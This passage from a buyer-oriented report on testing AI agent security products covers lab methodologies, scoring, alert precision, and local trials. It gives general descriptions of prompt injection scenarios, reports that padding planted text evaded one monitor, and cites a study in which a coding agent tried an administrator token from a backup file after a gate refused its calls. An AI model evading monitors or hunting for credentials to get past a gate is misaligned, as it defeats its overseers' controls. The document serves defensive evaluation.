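| Configuration | Each product runs with its vendor's recommended default settings, without custom tuning |
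| Disputes and withdrawal | Vendors have two weeks to dispute results and can withdraw for only three reasons |
| Publication | SecureIQLab keeps editorial control |

The 18 products include Google's Model Armor, Check Point's Lakera, DeepKeep's firewall, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS and a product from F5. SecureIQLab says it considered these products, so it may not have tested all of them. Microsoft Defender, CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian and Koi are not on the list.

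Testing a product with its default settings prevents the vendor from sending an expert to tune it for the test, and many customers never change those settings. But this approach may be unfair to a product that needs to know a company's rules before it can enforce them. SecureIQLab lets vendors check the set-up before testing begins and promises to disclose any departure from the defaults. It does not explain who can obtain further details of the test scenarios. If vendors can, a buyer should find out how much they learned before the test.

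A vendor can withdraw if its product falls outside the scope, if it is not yet generally available, or if SecureIQLab decides that publishing the results would not serve the public interest. Dissatisfaction with a score is not a listed reason. However, vendors can request withdrawal until the end of the dispute phase, when they already have their preliminary results, and the "public interest" criterion gives the laboratory a lot of discretion. SecureIQLab would list a product withdrawn at that stage as "Tested, not published", so buyers would at least know that results exist.

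A laboratory that sells marketing rights still takes money from vendors after the test. Only vendors with good scores have a reason to buy these rights, so the laboratory earns more if several products do well. That could tempt it to make a test easy, or to create enough categories for many vendors to win one. A fixed fee paid in advance would not create this incentive, because the laboratory would earn the same from the test whatever the scores.

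At least one candidate for the comparison, F5, has also commissioned a test from SecureIQLab. SecureIQLab's *RSA Conference 2026* page describes its tests as "non-commissioned and funded entirely by SecureIQLab", which fits its comparative tests but can't be true of all its work. The plan declares no known conflicts of interest in the selection of vendors and doesn't mention the work for F5. Under AMTSO's standard, the final report should list the services that vendors could have bought from the laboratory.

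David Ellis, a SecureIQLab vice president, signed the plan's declaration of compliance. In April 2025, AMTSO listed him as a board member and its chief financial officer. Other laboratories and vendors also have people on the board, and the overlap is not evidence of favouritism, but it matters to a buyer deciding whether to treat AMTSO's confirmation as fully independent.

### What the 32 scenarios cover

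Of the 32 scenarios, 24 are attacks or other failures that a product should stop, and 8 test for false positives. The 24 failures involve text going into a model, the model's answers, and documents that an application retrieves for it. They include direct and indirect prompt injection, attempts to extract personal data, oversized prompts and toxic answers. One scenario checks for invented academic citations, which have little to do with an attacker.

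The false positive scenarios are well chosen. In one, a user quotes malicious text and asks for an analysis. Others include ticket and invoice numbers that resemble credentials, a request to explain a command without running it, and a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card. A support team's agents would handle such text every day, so these results could be more useful to a buyer than the attack scores.

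The test is less useful for judging protection against attacks on agents. SecureIQLab excludes "Standalone Agentic AI Firewalls and MCP Firewalls", which are products made to control what agents do and which tools they call. It places the tested products between an application and its model, where they inspect messages in both directions. Two scenarios come close to the support-ticket theft. One covers malicious shell commands that the model writes, and the other, called "excessive agency", covers unsafe plugin calls. SecureIQLab states that the second scenario does not evaluate a full system for running agents.

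A high score would therefore be evidence that a product filters a business application's messages well, but not that it can stop a coding agent on a laptop from reading a key and sending it elsewhere.

SecureIQLab planned to combine automated and manual attacks and to run each test case several times, both good practice. But the plan does not describe a run with the product switched off and has no separate category for model refusals. Without these, a buyer could not tell how many attacks would have caused harm in an unprotected application.

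### One score for blocking and logging

SecureIQLab gives a product credit for blocking an attack and for keeping a useful record of it:

| Result | Credit |
|---|---|
| Blocked and logged | 100% |
| Blocked but not logged | 75% |
| Logged but not blocked | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

Partial credit makes sense, because a record helps a team investigate an attack or replace a stolen key. But the combined score can hide how many attacks succeeded. Suppose three products each face 100 equally weighted attacks:

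| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked and logged | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Blocked but not logged | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Logged but not blocked | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Neither | 30 | 0 | 7 |
| Score | 70% | 70% | 69.75% |
| Attacks that succeed | 30 | 40 | 7 |

Products A and B get the same score, although ten more attacks succeed against B. B gets 60 points for the attacks it blocks and 10 more for logging the 40 attacks it lets through. Product C comes last, even though it stops far more attacks than A or B.

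The scale gives four thefts that each trigger an alert the same score as one prevented theft. For a stolen key, that might be reasonable if the alert arrives early enough for the company to replace the key. But if an agent has sent internal notes to a customer, the company can't take them back after an alert. Buyers will differ on how much an alert is worth, so they need the four counts behind each score.

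SecureIQLab promises to document which tests a product passed, partly passed or failed. That may not be enough, because "partly passed" could include both silent blocks and attacks that the product only logged. The real calculation is also more complicated than this example, because SecureIQLab weights attacks by risk and relevance to businesses. The plan does not give the weights or explain how the score includes false positive scenarios, where blocking would be the wrong response.

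### The results due in July

SecureIQLab planned to begin testing on May 18, 2026, open disputes on June 22 and publish on July 20. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the public record of the test, gives the same publication date. SecureIQLab said in a separate announcement that it aimed to have results for the Black Hat security conference that summer.

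Web and news searches found no results from the test. SecureIQLab may have delayed them, as the plan allowed, or published them somewhere the searches did not cover. Their absence is not evidence that the products did badly, but without them a buyer can't yet use this test to choose between the 18 products, and a vendor can't use the plan alone as proof that its product works.

AMTSO lists the test as TP193. The declaration at the end of SecureIQLab's plan instead has TP158, the number of the laboratory's cloud firewall test. This is probably a copying error, but a buyer who searched for TP158 could mistake the firewall test's record for the AI test's.

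### NSS Labs' programme

NSS Labs has a second programme, for guardrails and AI firewalls, which comes closer to covering agents. In April, NSS Labs (2026) announced a method that tests eight areas, including the security of agents and their tool calls, prompt injection, data theft, accuracy in enforcing policies, and speed. The attacks include planted documents and misuse of tools, in hundreds of thousands of variations.

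NSS Labs does not show vendors all the test cases beforehand, which should make it harder to prepare a product for the test. It tests each product on the functions that its vendor has publicly documented and does not intend to name a single winner. This is fair to specialised products, but a buyer can't use total scores to rank a product that claims to control tool calls against one that doesn't, because the totals cover different tests. The functions that a product lacks may then matter more than its score.

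The programme's lead partner is Keysight, which builds test environments and helps NSS Labs develop and run the tests. Keysight stands to gain from a larger market for security testing, whichever guardrail does best.

As part of the preparatory work, NSS Labs (2026) developed two white papers on AI security with three other companies, AWS, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. One of the papers gives buyers questions to ask about a product. In *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, Knowles (2026) quotes F5 and Microsoft staff praising the work as a framework for evaluating AI systems.

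A vendor that helps to write the questions could steer them towards what its product does well. The white papers are separate from the test method, though, so these three vendors did not necessarily influence the test. NSS Labs invited comments on the method from other vendors and from companies that use AI. The number of attack variations is not much reassurance. How NSS Labs chose them matters more, as does whether it asked any of these vendors to supply attacks or comment on particular test cases.

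NSS Labs acknowledged when it announced Keysight's role in March that no standardised testing had yet independently validated AI guardrails. Its news up to the end of June contains no test results for AI guardrails, and a web search found none.

NSS Labs has published results for other kinds of product in the meantime. Its *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) reports a test of a cloud service that filters employees' internet traffic. The service blocked 4,807 of 4,873 malware samples and wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples.

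NSS Labs published its counts, so readers can check its percentages, and one does not match. It reports that the service stopped 311 of 317 exploits (attacks that use flaws in software), which is 98.1%, but gives the rate as 99.05%. The laboratory may have given serious exploits more weight, but the announcement does not explain the difference or mention who paid for the test.

### What the established tests contribute

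A common test can reveal differences in performance that a buyer would miss by relying on a list of features and certificates. In March, SecureIQLab (2026) published results for 12 cloud firewalls that it had installed on identical machines in Amazon's cloud and exposed to more than 4,500 attacks. Their security scores ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%, although their makers advertise them in similar terms. The products averaged 94.3% on compliance but 48.7% against advanced methods of evading detection.

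The evasion score does not directly measure how well a firewall restricts an agent to approved destinations, because a firewall can block a connection to an unlisted address without recognising the attack behind it. The score is more relevant if an attacker sends malware to the agent's computer through an approved destination, such as a public code repository.

Vendors' summaries of such a test can differ from the laboratory's. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reports that its firewall was the "top overall performer" among 11 vendors, with a security score of 99.07%. In the laboratory's announcement, there were 12 vendors and the highest score was 98.5%. A later correction, for example, may explain the difference, but a buyer should get the figures from the full report and check its version.

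SecureIQLab also took almost five months to publish the comparison after it finished testing in October 2025. A delay like that matters more for agent security products, because vendors add functions and support for more agents every few months.

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, tests how well security products for business computers protect against malicious websites and files, and counts their false alarms. These tests are relevant when an agent downloads malware, as in the LiteLLM incident, because the product has to recognise the same harmful program whether a person or an agent installed it. They also give buyers several years of results, which most agent security products are too new to have.

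The American non-profit MITRE runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, which imitate the methods of real intruder groups step by step. MITRE publishes what each product detected and does not name a winner. A security team can use the results to see at what point in an attack its EDR product would first raise an alert. The round published in December 2025 imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda.

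CrowdStrike took part in that round but Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not, so a buyer could not use it to compare CrowdStrike with those three. A vendor may decline because taking part requires money and engineers' time, so its absence doesn't show that its product is weak. But when vendors choose whether to take part, the results may describe the ones that expected to do well.

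The firewall test sent attacks through a network, while the endpoint tests use malware or the methods of human intruders. None of these tests was designed around an AI agent carrying out a task, so a product could do well in all of them and still miss the support-ticket theft.

### The case for letting vendors pay and take part

Testing agents properly is expensive. A laboratory has to build realistic company systems, pay for model use, repeat each attack and hire people who can adapt to every product. Buyers benefit from the results but rarely pay for them, so the money usually comes from vendors, before or after the test. If laboratories refused all vendor money, many products would probably have no outside test.

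Vendor participation can also make a test more accurate, because the vendor can notice that its product lost contact with its cloud service or that the laboratory switched off an important function. AMTSO's standard requires a laboratory to contact the vendor if, for example, detection suddenly falls from 90% to 0%, because a faulty set-up is a likely cause. Publishing that result would mislead buyers and harm the vendor.

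Vendors can also use the results to repair their products. SDxCentral's *Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet Given All Clear After Firewall Hiccups* describes how NSS Labs' researchers got past both companies' firewalls by manipulating how network traffic was assembled. The vendors cooperated and fixed the weaknesses, which made their customers safer. CyberRatings.org, the testing firm that NSS Labs worked with, recommended both products after new tests. Buyers still need the first result because a company that hasn't installed the fix remains exposed.

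The conflict of interest can bias results even if everyone is honest. A laboratory makes many small choices, such as whether an ambiguous case counts as a block and which attacks are realistic. If the same vendors return every year, it may start to decide doubtful cases in their favour without meaning to. Vendors also put more effort into disputing mistakes that lower their scores than mistakes that raise them, so scores will tend to rise over several rounds of corrections even if every correction is justified.

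Self-funding reduces the pressure on a lab before a test but doesn't remove it. SecureIQLab also sells reprints and badges for its firewall comparison. Even so, it published an average below 50% for advanced evasion, which suggests the test wasn't designed only to please customers.

Of the six decisions, control over the attacks and publication probably matters more than the source of the money. A vendor that receives the attack list a month early has a great deal of power over its score even if it pays nothing, while one that pays a fixed fee in advance has little if it doesn't see the attacks and can't stop publication. For agent security products, a laboratory could charge every vendor the same fee before testing and commit to publishing all results. It could also publish the scores from before and after disputes, so buyers could see how much the vendors' objections had changed them.

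## Reading test results and choosing what to deploy

Even a fair test covers a limited set of cases, usually with far more attacks than a company faces on an ordinary day. Before relying on a score, a security team should convert it into the number of alerts its analysts would have to open and the number of attacks that would still succeed.

### How uncertain a score is

Uber's ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks in ADR-Bench, or 67%. Another 42 attacks of the same kinds would probably give a somewhat different count. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for yes-or-no results, runs from 52% to 79%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that the usual textbook formula gives misleading intervals on small tests, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

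Scores for single categories are much less certain. ADR caught one of the five attacks that abused permissions, and the interval for that detection rate runs from 4% to 62%.

A count of zero is uncertain too. ADR raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, but a product with a true false positive rate of 1.15% would also raise none about 5% of the time. A 1.15% rate would produce about 115 false alerts in 10,000 harmless sessions. Dividing three by the number of harmless tasks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit on the true rate. The Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, puts the limit a little higher, at 1.46%. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates that the Wilson limit falls to 0.038% when there are no false alarms in 10,000 harmless samples.

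All these figures assume that the company's sessions resemble the ones in the test. They often don't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### From a score to a day's alerts

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and 10 of them contain an attack. A product with 67% recall would flag about 7 of the 10. If it also flagged 1% of the 9,990 legitimate sessions, it would raise about 100 false alerts, and only 6% of its alerts would be real.

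Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula:

> precision = (attack share × recall) ÷ (attack share × recall + legitimate share × false positive rate)

With 10,000 sessions, it gives these results:

| Attacks | Recall | False positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
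| 10 | 67% | 1% | 7 | 100 | 6% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 67% | 1% | 67 | 99 | 40% |
| 1,391 (the share in ADR-Bench) | 67% | 1% | 932 | 86 | 92% |

The same product has 92% precision with the benchmark's share of attacks and 6% with a more realistic share. When attacks are rare, catching nearly all of them hardly improves precision, but cutting false positives by 90% improves it a lot.

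If an analyst needs 15 minutes per alert, the 107 alerts in the first row would take about 27 hours of work a day, more than three people can do full time. The product would still miss about three of the ten attacks, or between two and five if its recall is as uncertain as ADR's. If it only reports sessions after they end, it won't prevent the seven it detects either.

A team can also work backwards from the number of alerts it can handle, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends for setting a detector's threshold. A team that runs 10,000 sessions a day and can investigate 20 false alerts needs a false positive rate of 0.2% or less. To support that rate, a test would need about 1,500 legitimate sessions with no false alarms, so ADR-Bench's 260 harmless tasks are too few.

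### Why benchmark precision doesn't carry over

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal sessions, the bad cases made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share.

They then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. One detector scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions contained attacks, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with about 12 false alerts for every real one.

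Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions in the test. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of those that resembled an attack. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A company whose agents handle credentials and large exports all day should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

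A false-block rate measured per tool call can also look low when many tasks are affected. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. Tasks in ADR-Bench average 28.5 tool calls. If the errors were independent, about 11% of tasks that long would have at least one false block. In Claude Code, the agent can usually just retry after a false block, but a product that ended the session each time would be very disruptive at the same rate.

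A detector can be useful even when attacks are rare. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports 80.1% precision for a Microsoft detector on 1,088 real alerts from 208 organisations. Customers graded those alerts, and the ones they chose to grade may not be typical. Forrester's *Gold Rush Or Fool's Gold?*, which promotes the analyst firm's paid research, warns against relying on customers' ratings to check an AI feature. The precision is still much higher than the base-rate examples might suggest. The detector appears to look for missing parts of incidents that Microsoft's tools have already flagged, and real attacks are more common in those incidents than in ordinary traffic.

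*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns impersonation, points out that checking only high-value decisions can raise the share of attacks among the cases checked, and therefore the precision. A company could apply this to agents by sending an analyst only the suspicious sessions that also accessed credentials or production systems.

Li and colleagues report that in Uber's production data, credential leaks are relatively common and most other kinds of attack are extremely rare. ADR's overall precision there may therefore depend heavily on its alerts for credential leaks and be a poor guide to the precision of its alerts for rarer attacks.

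### When a result stops applying

Switching to a stronger model can make a security check worse. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the language models that approve or block actions in the automatic modes of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They recorded the agents' actions, then sent them to a stronger model from the same company.

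With the stronger model, Claude Code's checker wrongly approved 1 of 24 forbidden actions, down from 10 with the old model. But the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. The number of legitimate actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 of 224. A buyer who looked only at wrongly approved actions would have mistaken this for a big improvement. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger models wrongly approved slightly more forbidden actions than the old ones.

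Changing the model inside a monitor can also have opposite effects on different tests. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall, with Llama 3.3 and with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Switching from Llama to Claude reduced false positives from 17% to 4% on AgentDojo but increased them from 22% to 31% on AgentDrift.

Detectors that have learned which tools an agent normally uses become less reliable when the agent gets new ones. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from one of their detectors, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. The detectors they trained on AgentDrift also did no better than chance on AgentDojo. They therefore advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts.

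An attacker can change the conditions too. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut one detector's recall from 77% to 3%, because the detector had learned to associate short tool results with attacks. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

Results for the same product can vary widely depending on which actions are tested. Anthropic found that Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real use, while Yang and colleagues found that it missed 54% of 24 forbidden actions in a benchmark. The confidence intervals are wide (roughly 9% to 30% and 35% to 72%) but don't overlap. The tests used different versions of the classifier's model, and many of the benchmark's rules were missing from the user's request, so another company can't use either figure to predict its own results.

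A product update can change test results even when the attacks stay the same. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic mode the default on several Claude Code plans, including Team. If a company on the Team plan had not set its own default, a July test would have measured users' approvals, and a September test would have measured the decisions of automatic mode's classifier.

A security team can decide in advance what should trigger a new test:

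| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The agent or the security product gets a new model | The most damaging actions, with both attacks and legitimate tasks |
| The company switches to a different agent | The whole trial, including whether the product supports the new agent |
| The agent gains a tool, a data source or a permission | Attacks that the new access makes possible |
| The product changes its rules or default settings | Legitimate tasks, and whether the product still blocks as well as alerts |
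| Staff use the agent for a new kind of work | False positives on that work |
| A new attack appears, or the vendor fixes a weakness | The attack itself and several reworded versions |
| Three months pass with no known change | A small fixed set, since cloud services can change without notice |

*Agent Security RFI* notes that it is hard to confirm that a fix to an agent also works in other contexts, which is why rewording the test attacks matters after a fix. A small set of attacks will reveal only large changes. A product that stops 20 attacks out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of about 14%.

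### Running a local trial

A company can get more relevant evidence from a small trial of its own than from a large benchmark of other people's agents. It can use AMTSO's categories in that trial, along with AMTSO's check with the product switched off.

1. **Choose the three most damaging actions.** Start with what the agent's account can do, such as deleting a database, and not with attacks that happen to be in the news. Include at least one action that the agent might take by mistake.
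2. **Build a safe copy.** Use synthetic secrets, invented customer data and test servers that the company controls.
3. **Tighten the current tools and run them alone.** If the team leaves free improvements until later, the new product will get credit for harm that a simple setting could have prevented.
4. **Add the candidate product.** Run the same attacks and legitimate tasks with and without it, alternating between the two. Keep to a normal pace, because speed can trigger alarms. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, a monitor flagged the test program itself for sending about 250 samples a second.
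5. **Cut the product's connection to its own servers.** The agent may stop, or it may carry on with no protection and no warning.
6. **Compare the results.** Count the harm that occurred, the legitimate work interrupted, the delay, and the time analysts spent on alerts.

Each test attack needs a similar legitimate task for comparison, because current tools may flag both. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested broad monitoring of files and system calls (the requests programs make to the operating system). The monitoring detected most or all of the attack operations but also flagged normal agent activity.

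Suppose a company tests a coding agent with 20 working attacks for each of three actions, and with 300 legitimate tasks. These results are invented:

| | Current tools, tightened | With the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Production data deleted, of 20 attacks | 14 | 5 |
| Credential sent outside, of 20 attacks | 6 | 3 |
| Altered code deployed, of 20 attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Legitimate tasks interrupted, of 300 | 3 | 12 |
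| False alerts, from 300 legitimate tasks | 2 | 8 |
| Median delay per task | none | 6 seconds |

The candidate reduces harmful outcomes from 24 to 9. If developers run 400 tasks a day, it would also cause 12 more interruptions and 8 more false alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, those alerts would take two hours. The team should base this estimate only on the legitimate tasks, since attacks are far more common in the trial than in normal use.

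Of the 15 harmful outcomes the candidate prevented, 9 were deletions. An account that cannot delete production data would have prevented all 14 of the deletions that the current tools let through. With such an account, the candidate would reduce harmful outcomes from 10 to 4 in 40 attacks. Some of that reduction could be luck because there are so few cases, so the team should repeat those attacks before it pays for the product.

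### Questions for the vendor

A short trial can't reveal how a product performs over a year. The buyer guide that NSS Labs developed with three guardrail vendors covers some of what is missing. Its claim that vendors who avoid testing show "immaturity" suits a company that sells tests, but its questions are good ones. They include:

- **What happens when a check times out?** The product should behave predictably, record the failure and alert someone. A buyer whose business depends on the protection can ask for a contractual commitment.
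- **How well does it work with each model?** The vendor should have separate results for different models, a timetable for supporting new versions, and temporary protection until then.
- **What are the results in production?** NSS Labs recommends asking for detection rates, false positives and delay over a meaningful period.
- **Can the customer keep testing?** The contract can give the buyer the right to run periodic red-team exercises and automated attempts to bypass the product.
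- **Can it explain a decision months later?** Besides the user's request and the agent's actions, the logs should include the user's permissions and the version of the rule that the product applied.

A vendor can count the attacks its product caught in production, but it usually doesn't know how many the product missed. The buyer should therefore treat production figures with some caution and ask how the vendor calculated the detection rate.

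NSS Labs also distinguishes between limits that the system enforces and instructions that an agent is supposed to follow. It recommends enforced limits for anything critical to security.

### Choosing between four options

A company should use the trial results and the vendor's answers to make one of four decisions about each dangerous action. It may well make different decisions about different actions by the same agent.

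| Decision | When it makes sense | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the permission | One success would do unacceptable or irreversible harm, or the agent rarely needs the access | Staff may share broader credentials to get around the limit |
| Keep and tighten current tools | After free changes, they prevent the harm with few interruptions | New tools or permissions may open a gap |
| Enable an extension from the current vendor | A gap remains, and the extension closes it for the agents the company uses | Preview features, unsupported agents and extra storage costs |
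| Add a specialist product | The extension leaves serious harm that the specialist clearly prevents, and analysts can handle its alerts | Another contract, another store of sensitive data, and a vendor that a competitor may buy |

Withholding a permission comes first because an attacker can try more than once. In the invented trial, the candidate let through 5 of 20 attempts to delete data. If each attempt had the same 25% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Alerts might lead the company to stop the attacker earlier, but a single deletion could be enough to cause the harm.

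The company should keep its current tools unless the extension does better in testing, because the extension adds cost and gives another program access to the agent's data.

### A coding agent with production access

The agent in this example edits code on a developer's laptop and can change the live database, so it could do serious harm even without an attacker. Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes includes attempts to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. Anthropic says automatic mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

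Clear instructions help prevent forbidden actions. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the tools' output. The checkers approved between 67% and 92% of such actions before those rules were added, and between 8% and 26% afterward. When the agents repeated the operations tasks with the rules in place, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The tasks involved no attacker, so the result doesn't show that written rules would stop a hijacked agent.

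*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules with a gate, a program that refuses destructive requests. With neutral instructions and no gate, coding agents crossed a forbidden boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one case, it refused an agent's calls to a "purge" function seven times. The agent reported that the gate had refused every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

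The company should not give this agent permission to change or delete production data. The agent can work on a copy with invented or masked customer records and propose changes as code. A developer then reviews each proposal in the normal release process, which gives them more time and context than an approval prompt. The company also has to remove production credentials from any files the agent can read, or the agent may find them and use them to change production data anyway.

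The laptop still needs protection against stolen credentials and malicious packages. The company can keep its EDR and network allowlist, then try the EDR vendor's agent extension in audit mode. A specialist product is worth considering only if the extension doesn't support the agent or misses attacks that matter. If an emergency requires production access, an administrator can grant it for one task, with a time limit and a recent backup in place.

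### A read-only document assistant

The second agent answers employees' questions about internal documents. It can't change files, send messages or run commands, so the worst outcomes are revealing confidential information to the wrong employee and giving a false answer based on a tampered document. Its answers could also leak data outside the company if the program displaying them automatically loads images from external addresses.

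Most of the protection can come from the company's current tools. The search system should retrieve only documents the employee asking is allowed to open. The team can check this by asking the same question from two accounts with different permissions. NSS Labs treats it as a warning sign if a product can't show that the answers differ when they should. The company can also block outside images in answers and limit who can edit important documents.

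A specialist guardrail would be hard to justify at first. If employees ask 5,000 questions a day, a false positive rate of 1% would interrupt about 50 questions daily. The company could enable an extension it already pays for, provided it interrupts few ordinary questions in a trial.

Permissions don't solve every problem. NSS Labs warns that an employee may ask several harmless questions and combine the answers into something sensitive. If the documents include merger plans or medical records, the company may deny the assistant access to those files by leaving them out of its index.

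The decision should change if the assistant gains new abilities. If it were given an email tool, a planted instruction could make it send a document to an outsider, so the company would need to repeat the trial before switching the tool on.
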